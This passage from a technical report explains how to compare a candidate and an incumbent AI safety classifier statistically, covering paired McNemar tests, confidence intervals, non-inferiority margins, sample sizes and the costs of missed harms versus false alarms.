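| | Candidate catches | Candidate misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent catches | 425 | 25 | 450 |
| Incumbent misses | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 430 | 70 | 500 |

The classifiers agree on 470 of the 500 examples, so these cancel out of the difference in recall. The other 30 are discordant pairs, on which one classifier catches the harm and the other misses it. If only the incumbent catches b of the n examples and only the candidate catches c, the candidate's loss of recall is (b − c)/n, here (25 − 5)/500, or 4 percentage points.

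If the two classifiers had the same true recall, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favor either one. McNemar's test (1947) checks whether the split is more uneven than chance would plausibly produce. Its statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), which here is 400/30 = 13.3, and the p-value is about 0.0003. The unpaired test gave a p-value of 0.051 because it counted variation in the examples' difficulty as noise twice, although that difficulty affects both classifiers alike.

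Miller brought this argument to language-model evaluation in 2024, recommending that researchers analyze the differences question by question when two models take the same test. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference without requiring more questions if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied McNemar's test to replacing a model with an optimized version. They compute the exact probability that at least b of b + c fair coin tosses favor the incumbent, which is 0.00016 for 25 of 30.

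Discordant pairs alone do not show that a model has become worse. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model again, or ran it on different hardware or software, its answers changed between right and wrong on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions. Rounding errors caused these changes. They went in both directions about equally, so McNemar's test found no significant loss, but an operator who only counted disagreements would have raised a false alarm.

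Statisticians disagree about the exact version of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact version was overly cautious, with a false-positive rate barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, against a nominal 5%. The mid-p version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed split from the exact one-sided p-value, never exceeded 5% and needed fewer pairs to detect a difference. Mid-p is therefore preferable in small tests for a loss of recall, because an overly cautious test lets more bad candidates through. With thousands of discordant pairs, as in the experiments by Kübler and colleagues, the versions hardly differ.

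### An interval for the difference

A p-value doesn't tell the operator how much recall the candidate loses. Newcombe's interval does, and it uses the Wilson limits that the operator already has. Let p̂₁ and p̂₂ be the recalls of the incumbent and the candidate, l₁, u₁, l₂ and u₂ their Wilson limits, and φ the correlation between the two classifiers' verdicts. The limits for the loss p̂₁ − p̂₂ are

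lower: (p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √[(p̂₁ − l₁)² − 2φ(p̂₁ − l₁)(u₂ − p̂₂) + (u₂ − p̂₂)²]

upper: (p̂₁ − p̂₂) + √[(u₁ − p̂₁)² − 2φ(u₁ − p̂₁)(p̂₂ − l₂) + (p̂₂ − l₂)²].

In the table, φ is (425 × 45 − 25 × 5)/√(450 × 50 × 430 × 70), or 0.73, and the interval runs from 1.9 to 6.3 points. On the example service, the candidate would miss 19 to 63 more of the 1,000 harmful exchanges each day. Setting φ to zero, as if the samples were independent, would widen the interval, which would then run from just below zero to 8.1 points.

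Tango's interval extends Wilson's idea to paired data. It contains every loss that a test would not reject when the standard error is calculated as if that loss were the true one. It has no simple formula, but software can find the limits numerically. Here they are 2.0 and 6.4 points.

In small tests, avoiding the simple Wald interval matters more than choosing between Newcombe's and Tango's. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Erdoğan and Gülhan, 2016) reviews simulations of many intervals for paired differences in medical tests. Those studies disagree on the best interval, but several favor Tango's or Newcombe's, and they find that Wald performs poorly with few patients. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons of two language models on up to 100 shared questions. In small samples, the normal approximation, which Wald uses, and the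 bootstrap both gave intervals that were too narrow, and a Bayesian model of the pairs did better.

### Not worse by more than a margin

Operators often consider a candidate because it is cheaper or because the supplier is withdrawing the incumbent. The candidate then doesn't need to be better, as long as it is not much worse. A non-inferiority test checks whether the data rule out a loss as large as the margin δ, the largest loss the operator will accept, whereas a superiority test checks whether they rule out a difference of zero. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops a non-inferiority test for prediction models and recommends it for candidates whose advantages, such as lower cost, do not appear in their accuracy.

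The non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the candidate's loss is at least δ. The operator accepts the candidate only if the data contradict this, meaning that the upper limit of the interval for the loss is below δ. For a one-sided error rate of 5%, the operator uses a 90% interval, and a candidate whose true loss is exactly δ will pass 5% of the time. If the test is too small, the operator now keeps the incumbent instead of accepting the candidate by default.

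A second candidate is tested on the same 500 harmful examples. The incumbent alone catches 16 and the candidate alone catches 14, so the loss is 0.4 points. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.7, which is far from significant. But the upper limit for the loss is 2.3 points by Tango's method, or 23 more missed exchanges a day. If the operator will accept a loss of at most 2 points, this candidate hasn't passed, although it may well be as good as the incumbent.

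In a large test, a loss can be statistically significant but still small enough to accept. In one comparison by Kübler and colleagues, a model that kept part of its working memory at lower precision scored 0.79 points below the original on 25,282 questions. The p-value was 0.00002, so the loss was almost certainly real. With their standard error of 0.19 points, the upper limit on the loss is about 1.1 points, so a user willing to lose up to two points could accept the lower-precision model.

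The margin should weigh the harm from extra misses against the candidate's savings, and the operator has to set it before seeing the results. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether compressed coding models are non-inferior with a margin of 3 points on 542 tasks, and discloses that the margin was chosen after the data were seen. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.051 for two of the model sizes, so a slightly wider margin would have made both results significant.

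### How many harmful examples

For each harmful example, let D be 1 if only the incumbent catches the harm, −1 if only the candidate does, and 0 if they agree. The observed loss is the average of D over the n harmful examples in the test. Let d be the true loss and ψ the discordant share, the proportion of harmful examples on which the verdicts differ. The variance of D is then ψ − d². When the two classifiers are equally good, d is zero and the standard error of the observed loss is √(ψ/n).

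The candidate passes if the observed loss plus zα standard errors is below δ. Since the true loss is zero, the observed loss stays below zβ standard errors with probability 1 − β, which is the power. The test is therefore just large enough when

δ = (zα + zβ)√(ψ/n), so n = (zα + zβ)²ψ/δ².

For a one-sided error rate of 5% and 80% power, zα is 1.645 and zβ is 0.842, so (zα + zβ)² is 6.18. With a discordant share of 6% and a margin of 2 points, n is 6.18 × 0.06/0.02², or about 930 harmful examples. The test would contain about 56 discordant pairs, and the candidate would pass if its observed loss were below roughly 0.7 points.

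If each classifier had its own sample, 2p(1 − p) would replace ψ, where p is the recall. At 90% recall that is 18%, and the operator would need about 2,800 harmful examples for each classifier, or 5,600 in all. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar gain in 40 comparisons of language models. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis.)

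The next table gives the number of harmful examples for other margins and discordant shares, rounded up to the next ten.

| Discordant share | Margin 1 point | Margin 2 points | Margin 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,860 | 470 | 80 |
| 6% | 3,710 | 930 | 150 |
| 12% | 7,420 | 1,860 | 300 |
| 18% | 11,130 | 2,790 | 450 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many examples. The smallest entries are rough because they rely on the normal approximation, which needs more discordant pairs. With a discordant share of 3%, 80 examples would contain only two or three.

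The operator usually doesn't know the discordant share in advance. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses a planning range from the difference between the two recalls to the share expected if the classifiers' errors were unrelated. For two classifiers with 90% recall, the range is 0% to 18%. An operator who knows nothing about the candidate can plan for 18%. Singh's figures suggest that models with a common origin disagree less, since the median discordant share was 4.8% for the vendor's compressed models and 12% across all 1,707 comparisons. A candidate from another supplier, with different training data, could easily have a higher share.

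The operator can replace the guess with a pilot, counting the disagreements in the first few hundred harmful examples and then recalculating n. If nobody looks at which classifier was right, this leaves the error rate of the final test almost unchanged, because the number of disagreements doesn't show which classifier is better. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* develops a method of this kind for medical tests.

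The formula also assumes that the candidate is as good as the incumbent. If its true loss is d, then δ − d replaces δ. With the same two-point margin, a candidate that is one point worse needs about 3,710 harmful examples to have an 80% chance of passing, while one that is one point better needs about 410. An operator who expects a small loss and finds it acceptable should size the test for that loss, or an acceptable candidate will probably fail.

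Testing for a difference or for equivalence takes more examples than testing for non-inferiority. Miller's formula gives about 1,170 examples to detect a two-point difference in either direction, with a two-sided error rate of 5% and the same discordant share. Showing equivalence, meaning that the difference is below two points in both directions, takes about 1,290. Singh's tables use the non-inferiority formula for equivalence, but an equivalence test of that size has only about 60% power, because the candidate can fail by being too much better as well as too much worse. Replacing a safety classifier usually calls for non-inferiority, since a candidate that catches more harm is acceptable.

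Standard sample-size calculators can give half the right number. Several return the sample size for each of two independent groups. Users who multiply this by one minus the correlation between the models forget that both models contribute variance. In Kotawala's example, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

### Finding 930 harmful examples

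At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample needs about 930,000 exchanges to include 930 harmful ones, which is more than most operators can label. They can instead collect harmful examples from sources such as past incidents and red-teaming, but the result then applies to that mix of harm and not necessarily to live traffic.

The paired design also lets the operator reduce the work by running both classifiers on the 930,000 exchanges and labeling only those on which they disagree. If they disagree on 6% of harmful exchanges and 0.4% of harmless ones, the operator has about 3,800 to label. The labels show how many more harmful exchanges the candidate misses than the incumbent, which is enough for the comparison. They aren't enough to calculate either classifier's recall, because harmful exchanges that both missed go unlabeled. The operator would also have to state the margin as extra misses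 per million exchanges, or use a separate estimate of prevalence to convert it.

Kübler and colleagues similarly propose shrinking fixed test sets by removing examples whose verdicts are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times with some randomness and dropped most of the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This reduced one test from 12,032 questions to 6,807 and kept 86% to 89% of the questions on which two compressed versions of the model differed from the original. The method suits a test for whether there is any loss. In a non-inferiority test, it would inflate the loss in percentage points, so the operator would have to rescale the margin for the smaller test.

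### Harmless examples and the balance of the test

The same formula applies to false alarms, with the discordant share and the margin measured on harmless examples. Suppose the operator will accept an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate, or about 1,000 more false alarms a day on the example service. If the classifiers disagree on 0.4% of harmless exchanges, n is 6.18 × 0.004/0.001², or about 25,000 harmless examples. These are easy to find because almost all exchanges are harmless.

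| | Harmful examples | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 points of recall | 0.1 points of false-positive rate |
| Margin in daily traffic | 20 more misses | 1,000 more false alarms |
| Discordant share | 6% | 0.4% |
| Examples for 80% power | 930 | 25,000 |
| Examples for 90% power | 1,290 | 34,300 |
| Random exchanges to label for 80% power | 930,000 | 25,000 |

Harmful examples would make up 3.6% of this test. The ratio of harmful to harmless examples should be ψ/δ² for the harmful class divided by ψ/δ² for the harmless class. The balance therefore depends on the two margins and the two discordant shares, and it need not be equal or match live traffic. Splitting 26,000 examples equally would give the test 14 times as many harmful examples as it needs and reduce its power for false alarms to about 56%. A random sample of 26,000 examples from live traffic would contain about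 26 harmful ones, too few to support any conclusion about recall. With a looser margin of 0.5 points for false alarms, the operator would need only about 990 harmless examples, and an equal split would be nearly right.

A candidate should pass the tests for both recall and false alarms. If each test has 80% power, an equally good candidate passes both only 64% of the time, assuming the results are independent. The table therefore includes a row for 90% power, which raises that chance to 81%.

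An operator who requires a candidate to pass on both measures should test each at the 5% significance level, and doesn't need a stricter one. A candidate that is unacceptable on either measure has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing both. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* (Shan, Amei and Young, 2015) uses a more lenient rule for medical tests, in which the two significance levels multiply to 5%, or about 22% each. Under that rule, a candidate that raised hardly any false alarms but whose recall was worse by exactly the margin would pass about 22% of the time.

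Their simulations show that the normal approximation can be unreliable in small tests. With 20 examples in each class and margins of five points, the joint test based on this approximation passed candidates exactly at both margins 12.9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 50 examples in each class, the rate was 8.2%. An exact method kept it just below 5% in both cases.

Combining harmful and harmless examples into a single accuracy score requires only one test, but it hides the trade-off between missed harmful prompts and false alarms. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten safety classifiers by running McNemar's test on their accuracy over 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. On such a test, a candidate that misses 20 more harmful prompts but raises 20 fewer false alarms scores the same as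 the incumbent, regardless of how serious each kind of error is.

### Harm categories and subgroups

All these numbers are for one comparison of overall recall. An operator who wants the same assurance for each of 13 harm categories needs at least 930 harmful examples in each, or about 12,000 in total. Even that is too few if the candidate has to pass in every category, because with 80% power in each, an equally good candidate would pass all 13 only about 5% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,100 examples per category, or nearly 28,000 in total, if the categories have the same discordant share and independent results.

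The significance level needs correcting when one favorable result among many is enough for a decision. If the operator would switch to the candidate only in the categories where it passes, each test adds another chance of a false pass. A candidate exactly at the margin in all 13 categories would pass at least one by luck about half the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 13 tests, this roughly doubles the required sample, to about 1,850 harmful examples per category. The required sample grows slowly as more tests are added, and Kotawala calculates that 40 two-sided comparisons multiply it by 2.11. Young used the same correction for the 45 possible pairs among ten classifiers, which lowered the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.0011.

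An operator who only wants a warning that some category has become worse can combine the categories. Kübler and colleagues suggest three ways of doing so:

- Adding up the discordant pairs from all categories works best when the loss is spread widely.
- Taking the category with the largest standardized drop, and simulating how large that drop would be by chance, works best when only one category has suffered.
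- Fisher's method, which combines the separate p-values, falls between the two.

They raise an alarm if any of the three is significant at 5%, which allows a false-alarm rate of up to 15%, though the rate was usually lower in their simulations. For a safety classifier, it is reasonable to accept a few extra investigations in order to notice a drop in performance on one kind of harm. The absence of alarms still does not prove non-inferiority in any category.

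Testing each language or user group separately multiplies the required numbers in the same way. With five languages, the margins above would take 930 harmful and 25,000 harmless examples per language, or 4,650 and 125,000 in all. Related examples raise these numbers further, because the design effect also applies to paired differences. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, a 6.6-point gap between two models came mainly from a few subjects, and allowing for this raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621.

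### Looking at the results early

An operator who checks the results as the labels come in and stops as soon as they look good is more likely to find a difference that isn't real. Five evenly spaced checks, each at a two-sided 5% level, raise the probability of a false finding to about 14%, and this probability approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

Sequential methods let the operator look at the results early by setting a stricter threshold at each look. With five planned looks, the O'Brien-Fleming design, which is very strict early on, raises the maximum sample by about 3%. The Pocock design, which is equally strict at every look, raises it by about 23%. With either design, the operator can often stop well before the maximum.

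Anytime-valid methods let the operator look at the results after every example and stop at any point. Kotawala found that such a method multiplied the required sample by 2.15 on a benchmark of 12,032 questions. A similar multiplier would raise the requirement of 930 harmful examples to about 2,000. A large difference can still end the test early. In Kotawala's simulation of two models 2.4 points apart, the sequential test reached its threshold after roughly 1,000 to 5,000 questions, while a test of fixed size would have needed 2,362. Planned looks need fewer examples for a single replacement decision. Anytime-valid methods better suit an operator who compares classifiers continuously and doesn't know in advance when the comparison will end.

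### Choosing the threshold on the test set

The operator also has to choose the candidate's threshold, and choosing it on the test set makes the results unreliable. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold until the candidate flags exactly 5 of 1,000 harmless examples. The measured false-positive rate is then 0.5% by construction. In 95% of such tests, the true rate at that threshold will be between about 0.16% and 1.02%, or between 1,600 and 10,200 false alarms a day. A non-inferiority test on the same 1,000 examples would be meaningless, because the operator fixed the measured rate by choosing the threshold.

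Picking the best-scoring of several settings tends to overstate its performance. If ten versions of a candidate all had a true recall of 90% and their results on 200 harmful examples were independent, the best of them would score about 93% on average. Versions of one classifier make many of the same errors, so the real bias would be smaller, but it would still favor the candidate over an incumbent whose threshold is already fixed. Zhong, Hartman and Zhang (2026), in *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes*, similarly warn that accuracy figures from the data used to develop a medical test can be too optimistic for planning a later study.

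Scoring rules can matter as much as thresholds. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's output, and its measured accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If a safety classifier can return a "controversial" verdict, the operator must similarly choose how to score it. The operator should set the threshold and scoring rules on one set of examples and compare the classifiers on another, so it will need more harmful examples than the 930 for the test.

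## Theory: unequal costs of missed harm and false alarms

When a candidate catches more harm but also flags more harmless traffic, the choice depends on how many false alarms the operator would accept to avoid one missed harm.

### The break-even cost ratio

Let π be the prevalence, c_m the cost of a missed harm and c_f the cost of a false alarm. If a replacement changes the miss rate by ΔM and the false-positive rate by ΔF, the expected loss per exchange changes by

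π·c_m·ΔM + (1 − π)·c_f·ΔF.

The operator should switch if this sum is negative. Suppose the candidate has a recall of 92%, two points above the incumbent's, and a false-positive rate of 0.6%, which is 0.1 points above. In a million exchanges on the example service, it catches 20 more harms and raises 999 more false alarms. It is better only if a miss costs more than about 50 false alarms. The general formula for this break-even ratio is

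k* = (1 − π)ΔF / (π·ΔR),

where ΔR is the gain in recall. The operator doesn't need either cost in money, only their ratio, k = c_m/c_f.

The break-even depends heavily on prevalence. For the same two classifiers, it would be about 100 at a prevalence of 0.05% and about 5 at 1%. The same effect occurs with medical tests. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* considers replacing one tuberculosis test with another whose recall is 7 percentage points higher but whose false positive rate is 13 points higher. At the paper's figure of 4.7% for the prevalence of latent infection in the United States, the switch would add about 38 false positives for each extra infection found.

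One way to set the ratio is to estimate both costs from business records. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) priced a human review from reviewers' time and pay, and an undetected moderation error from the revenue lost when customers leave. An error cost about as much as 1.6 reviews. If a false alarm costs one review, the candidate above would cost far more than it saved. But the estimate covers only the company's losses, not the harm to users, and it gives misses and false alarms the same cost. *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence and store-and-forward diabetic retinopathy screening* tries ratios of 10 to 1 and 20 to 1 without using monetary costs. *TWGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Taiwan, reports from field use that false alarms can also substantially degrade the user's experience and raise maintenance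 costs.

A single ratio also treats all misses as equally harmful. Suppose the 20 extra catches are the net result of catching 30 more cases of harassment and missing 10 more threats. If a missed threat does more than three times as much harm as a missed case of harassment, the candidate is worse even before the operator counts false alarms. The formula then needs a separate term for each category, with its own prevalence and harm per miss.

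### When the recall gain is uncertain

Suppose the 95% interval for the recall gain runs from 0 to 4 points. A paired test with about 570 harmful examples would give an interval this wide if the classifiers disagreed on 6% of them.

| True recall gain | More harms caught per million exchanges | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 40 | 25 |
| 2 points | 20 | 50 |
| 1 point | 10 | 100 |
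| 0.5 points | 5 | 200 |
| 0 points | 0 | None |

The break-even ratio could therefore be anything from 25 upward, and if there is no gain, no ratio justifies the extra false alarms. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms should keep the incumbent for any true gain in this interval. One who considers it as bad as 100 should switch if the gain is above one point, which has a probability of about 84% with no prior information about the gain.

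The increase in false alarms is also uncertain. With 25,000 harmless examples and disagreement on 0.4% of them, its interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18 points. Even if the recall gain were exactly two points, the break-even could be anywhere from 11 to 89.

Newcombe's method for comparing medical tests combines both uncertainties. *Composite endpoints for malaria case-management* explains that the analyst weights the two kinds of error, calculates a single difference between the tests with a confidence interval, and plots both against prevalence. The new test is superior at any prevalence where the whole interval lies above zero.

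An operator may not need to wait for such a result. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, argue that someone who must decide now should take the option with the higher expected benefit, whatever the p-value. In their example, a prediction model spares 9 in 100 patients an unnecessary biopsy, but with 600 patients the p-value is 0.058. Requiring significance would take four or five times as many patients, and comparing two similar models could take 10,000 to several million. They would use uncertainty to decide whether to collect more data, not to reject the better option.

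This argument is strongest when the operator has to replace the incumbent, as Perspective's users must by the end of 2026. An operator that can keep its incumbent for another month has a third option, which is to keep testing. This is worthwhile if the extra data could change the decision and the delay would do little harm.

### Margins that match the costs

The two non-inferiority margins in the previous section, 2 points of recall and 0.1 points of false-positive rate, imply a cost ratio. Suppose the operator will accept an extra loss of at most B per exchange, measured in false alarms. The margins that each use up this allowance are

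δ_R = B/(πk) for recall and δ_F = B/(1 − π) for the false-positive rate.

With k = 50 and B = 0.001, or 1,000 false alarms per million exchanges, the margins are 2 points for recall and 0.1 points for false alarms. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 500 false alarms needs a different pair. If the operator keeps the same margin for false alarms, the recall margin has to shrink to 0.2 points, and the test needs about 93,000 harmful examples instead of 930. An operator who can't find that many has to accept a larger B, because a looser recall margin would allow a larger loss.

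A candidate that is worse by the full margin on both measures increases the weighted loss by 2B. The operator can keep the total increase below B by halving both margins, which raises the requirement to about 3,700 harmful and 99,000 harmless examples. A single non-inferiority test on the weighted loss needs only half as many of each. However, this test lets a fall in false alarms offset a drop in recall, so an operator who would accept that trade only up to a point also needs a separate limit on recall.

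### Which mistake gets the 5%

Researchers usually choose a sample size by allowing a 5% chance of a Type I error and a 20% chance of a Type II error. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, objects that these numbers have no basis in the theory of testing, which ignores how much harm each error causes.

The convention can also assign its 5% and 20% error rates to the wrong mistakes. Suppose an operator switches unless the candidate shows a significant loss of recall. The 5% is then the chance of rejecting an equally good candidate, and the 20% is the chance of adopting one that is worse by the loss the test was sized to detect. If adopting a worse candidate is the more serious mistake, it should have the smaller probability. A non-inferiority test swaps the two rates, but 5% and 20% may still be poor choices.

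*Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* recommends choosing the two error rates together to minimize their average, weighted by the seriousness of each error. For example, suppose half of all candidates are as good as the incumbent and half are two points worse, and adopting a worse one does ten times as much harm as turning down a good one. The table below compares three rules for 930 harmful examples and a discordant share of 6%. The last column counts the harm of turning down one good candidate as 1.

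| Rule | Adopts a worse candidate | Turns down a good one | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch unless the loss is significant | 20% | 5% | 1.03 |
| Switch if non-inferior by 2 points | 5% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Switch if the observed loss is below 0.26 points | 1.5% | 37% | 0.26 |

The non-inferiority test's error rates of 5% and 20% would be the best choice if adopting a worse candidate were about 2.7 times as bad as turning down a good one. The reversed rates, 20% and 5%, suit an operator for whom adopting a worse candidate is about a third as bad as turning down a good one. That is hard to imagine for a safety classifier unless the candidate is far cheaper to run.

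Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, base a trial's sample size on the worst expected loss it allows instead of on error rates. Expected loss is the chance of choosing wrongly multiplied by the cost of that choice. Suppose only recall matters and the operator picks whichever classifier caught more of the 930 examples. By the normal approximation, the worst expected loss is about 1.4 extra misses a day. It rises to about 6.7 if the operator instead switches unless the drop in recall is statistically significant. With the first rule, keeping the worst expected loss below one extra miss a day takes about 1,700 harmful examples.

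### The evidence needed for a clean result

Costs also determine how strong a clean result has to be. Kaur derives the evidence threshold τ, the likelihood ratio that the result must reach, from a loss ratio L. This is the cost of deploying an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying a safe one needlessly. Deploying has the lower expected cost when the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1/L. A test result multiplies the prior odds O₀ by its likelihood ratio, so the result has to reach

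τ = 1/(L·O₀).

With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, τ is 0.01, so a clean result has to lower the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000, as shown in the earlier table of Kaur's sample sizes.

The required sample size rises only with the logarithm of the loss ratio L. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, raising L from 100 to 1,000 increases the sample size from 9,204 prompts to about 13,800, whereas a tenfold fall in the failure rate multiplies the sample size by ten. A rough guess at L is therefore good enough for planning, but the failure rate needs a more careful estimate.

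The cost ratio k compares one missed harm with one false alarm. To get from k to L, which compares adopting a worse candidate with delaying a good one, the operator also has to estimate how long a mistake would last. A candidate that misses 20 more harms a day for 90 days lets through 1,800 more in total, which is as bad as 90,000 false alarms if k is 50. If delaying a good candidate is as bad as 900 false alarms, L is 100.

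Few classifiers will catch every example in a large harmful set, but the same threshold works for results that include misses. Suppose the operator wants to know whether the miss rate is 10% or 5%, again with τ = 0.01. With no misses, 86 harmful examples are enough to meet the threshold, but a classifier that misses 5% would catch all 86 only about once in 80 attempts. With 500 harmful examples, the classifier could miss up to 30 and still meet the threshold.

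### Three ways to decide

An operator that can state k can minimize expected cost, which also determines the threshold, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the operator should flag everything with a probability of harm above 1/(1 + k), which is about 2% when k is 50. It should set both classifiers' thresholds this way before comparing them, since lowering the incumbent's threshold might achieve the same two-point gain in recall with fewer false alarms. The method assumes that the cost of each error is independent of the others. This assumption fails if reviewers can handle only a fixed number of flags a day, because every extra false alarm then takes the place of another case.

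In Neyman-Pearson classification, the operator caps the rate of the more serious error and minimizes the other, so the method doesn't need k. For a safety classifier, the operator might require a miss rate of at most 5% and then choose the threshold with the fewest false alarms. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes this version. Anthropic's team did the reverse for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fixing the refusal rate on ordinary conversations and accepting the resulting recall.

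A classifier that meets the error cap on a sample may still exceed it in use. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds on 1,000 simulated datasets so that the observed error just met a 5% cap. The true error was below 5% in only about half of them. They recommend a stricter threshold, calculated from the binomial distribution, that meets the cap with a chosen probability. For 95% confidence that the miss rate is within a 5% cap, the operator needs at least 59 held-out harmful examples and a threshold low enough for the classifier to catch every one. With 500 examples, the classifier can miss at most 16, or 3.2%.

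Capping one type of error can force a high rate of the other. In the same paper, the data on state-led mass killings contained only 60 onsets among 6,365 observations. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 40%, forecasters would have to accept missing up to about 20% of the killings. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) reduces both errors by leaving some cases undecided, which an operator would send to human reviewers. A cap can also make a small difference decisive. With a 10% cap on misses, a classifier that misses 9.9% and flags 0.5% of harmless traffic passes, while one that misses 10.1% and flags 0.1% fails. On the example service, choosing the first classifier over the second avoids two misses a day but adds about 4,000 false alarms.

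Decision curves suit an operator that can give only a range for k. They plot net benefit, which is the number of harms caught minus the number of false alarms divided by k. The table shows it per million exchanges, with both classifiers' thresholds held fixed. (A full decision curve would adjust them to each cost ratio.)

| One miss costs | Incumbent | Candidate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | −99 | −279 | No classifier |
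| 10 false alarms | 401 | 321 | Incumbent |
| 50 false alarms | 800 | 800 | Either |
| 100 false alarms | 850 | 860 | Candidate |
| 1,000 false alarms | 895 | 914 | Candidate |

If the operator is sure that a miss is as bad as 100 to 1,000 false alarms, it can prefer the candidate without a more exact figure. If its range is 20 to 200, the curves cross inside that range and the operator has to narrow it. Prevalence may be just as uncertain. *Comparison of three rapid diagnostic tests for bloodstream infections* therefore maps the best test for each combination of prevalence and relative importance.

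For most categories of harm, a decision curve is the most useful of the three because it shows whether the disputed number matters. Caps make more sense for the few categories where the operator would not accept more misses for the sake of convenience.

### Harms without a price

Some harms seem impossible to put a number on. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* concedes that the gains and losses behind net benefit are unknown in most applications and can't be measured. In *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, Huang (2026) makes a similar point about the anxiety and pain that follow a wrong diagnosis, and therefore prefers error-rate caps. The objection to assigning costs is even stronger for a classifier meant to stop someone from building a weapon that could kill thousands.

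The usual reply is that any fixed threshold already implies how heavily misses are weighted against false alarms. At a prevalence of 0.1%, raising the false-positive rate of the classifier tested in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* from 1% to 2% adds about 48 false alarms for each extra catch, and raising it from 2% to 5% adds about 176. An operator who considers these three settings and chooses 2% is acting as if one miss is as bad as 48 to 176 false alarms. A cap on an error rate also implies such a weighting. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, use this equivalence to solve problems with caps by finding the weights that would lead to the same classifier.

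The operator can't avoid trading missed harm against false alarms, but the trade-off its threshold implies may not be the right one. It may have copied the threshold from the supplier or chosen it to suit the number of reviewers. Catastrophic harm also remains hard to weigh against false alarms. If one exchange in 10 million is a serious attempt to get help with such a weapon, a two-point gain in recall stops one more attempt in every 500 million exchanges. An increase of 0.1 points in the false-positive rate would add about 500,000 false alarms over the same traffic. The operator could reasonably accept that many false alarms to stop one attempt, but its decision will depend on a guess about how often such attempts succeed. A separate cap for this category at least keeps that guess from determining the decision for harassment and spam.

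### What accuracy and F1 assume

Using a summary score such as accuracy or F1 also assumes a cost ratio, usually without the operator noticing. Accuracy counts every error equally, so when it is measured on live traffic, one miss counts the same as one false alarm. Under F1, one extra catch offsets (2/F1 − 1) extra false alarms, so the ratio depends on the classifier's performance. Both ratios change when the share of harmful examples in the test set differs from the share in live traffic. The table compares the incumbent with the 92%-recall candidate, first at the live prevalence of 0.1% and then on a test set that is half harmful.

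| Score | Incumbent | Candidate | Implied cost of a miss, in live false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, live traffic | 99.49% | 99.39% | 1 |
| F1, live traffic | 0.261 | 0.232 | About 7 |
| Accuracy, half harmful | 94.75% | 95.70% | 999 |
| F1, half harmful | 0.945 | 0.955 | About 1,100 |

Both scores favor the incumbent on live traffic and the candidate on the balanced set, even though each classifier has the same recall and false-positive rate on both. One false alarm among the balanced set's 1,000 harmless examples corresponds to 999 false alarms in a million live exchanges, but the score counts it as a single error. A developer who reports only F1 on a balanced benchmark therefore treats one miss as being as bad as about 1,100 false alarms.

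These scores are still common. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

*The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) shows that F1 can reverse a sensible ranking. It compares tests for a cancer with a prevalence of 20%, for which doctors would accept up to ten biopsies to find one more case. A test with 99% recall that wrongly flags 53% of healthy patients has the highest net benefit, and one with 60% recall that wrongly flags 10% has the lowest. Their order is reversed under F1, where the first has a score of 48% and the second 60%.

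A weighted version of F1 can give recall more importance, but the right weight changes with prevalence. One such version, F3, ranks the tests correctly at 20% prevalence. At 12.5% prevalence, it still ranks the test with 99% recall above the one with 90%, although each extra cancer found now takes 11 more biopsies, which is over the doctors' limit.

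## Benchmark experiments with guard models

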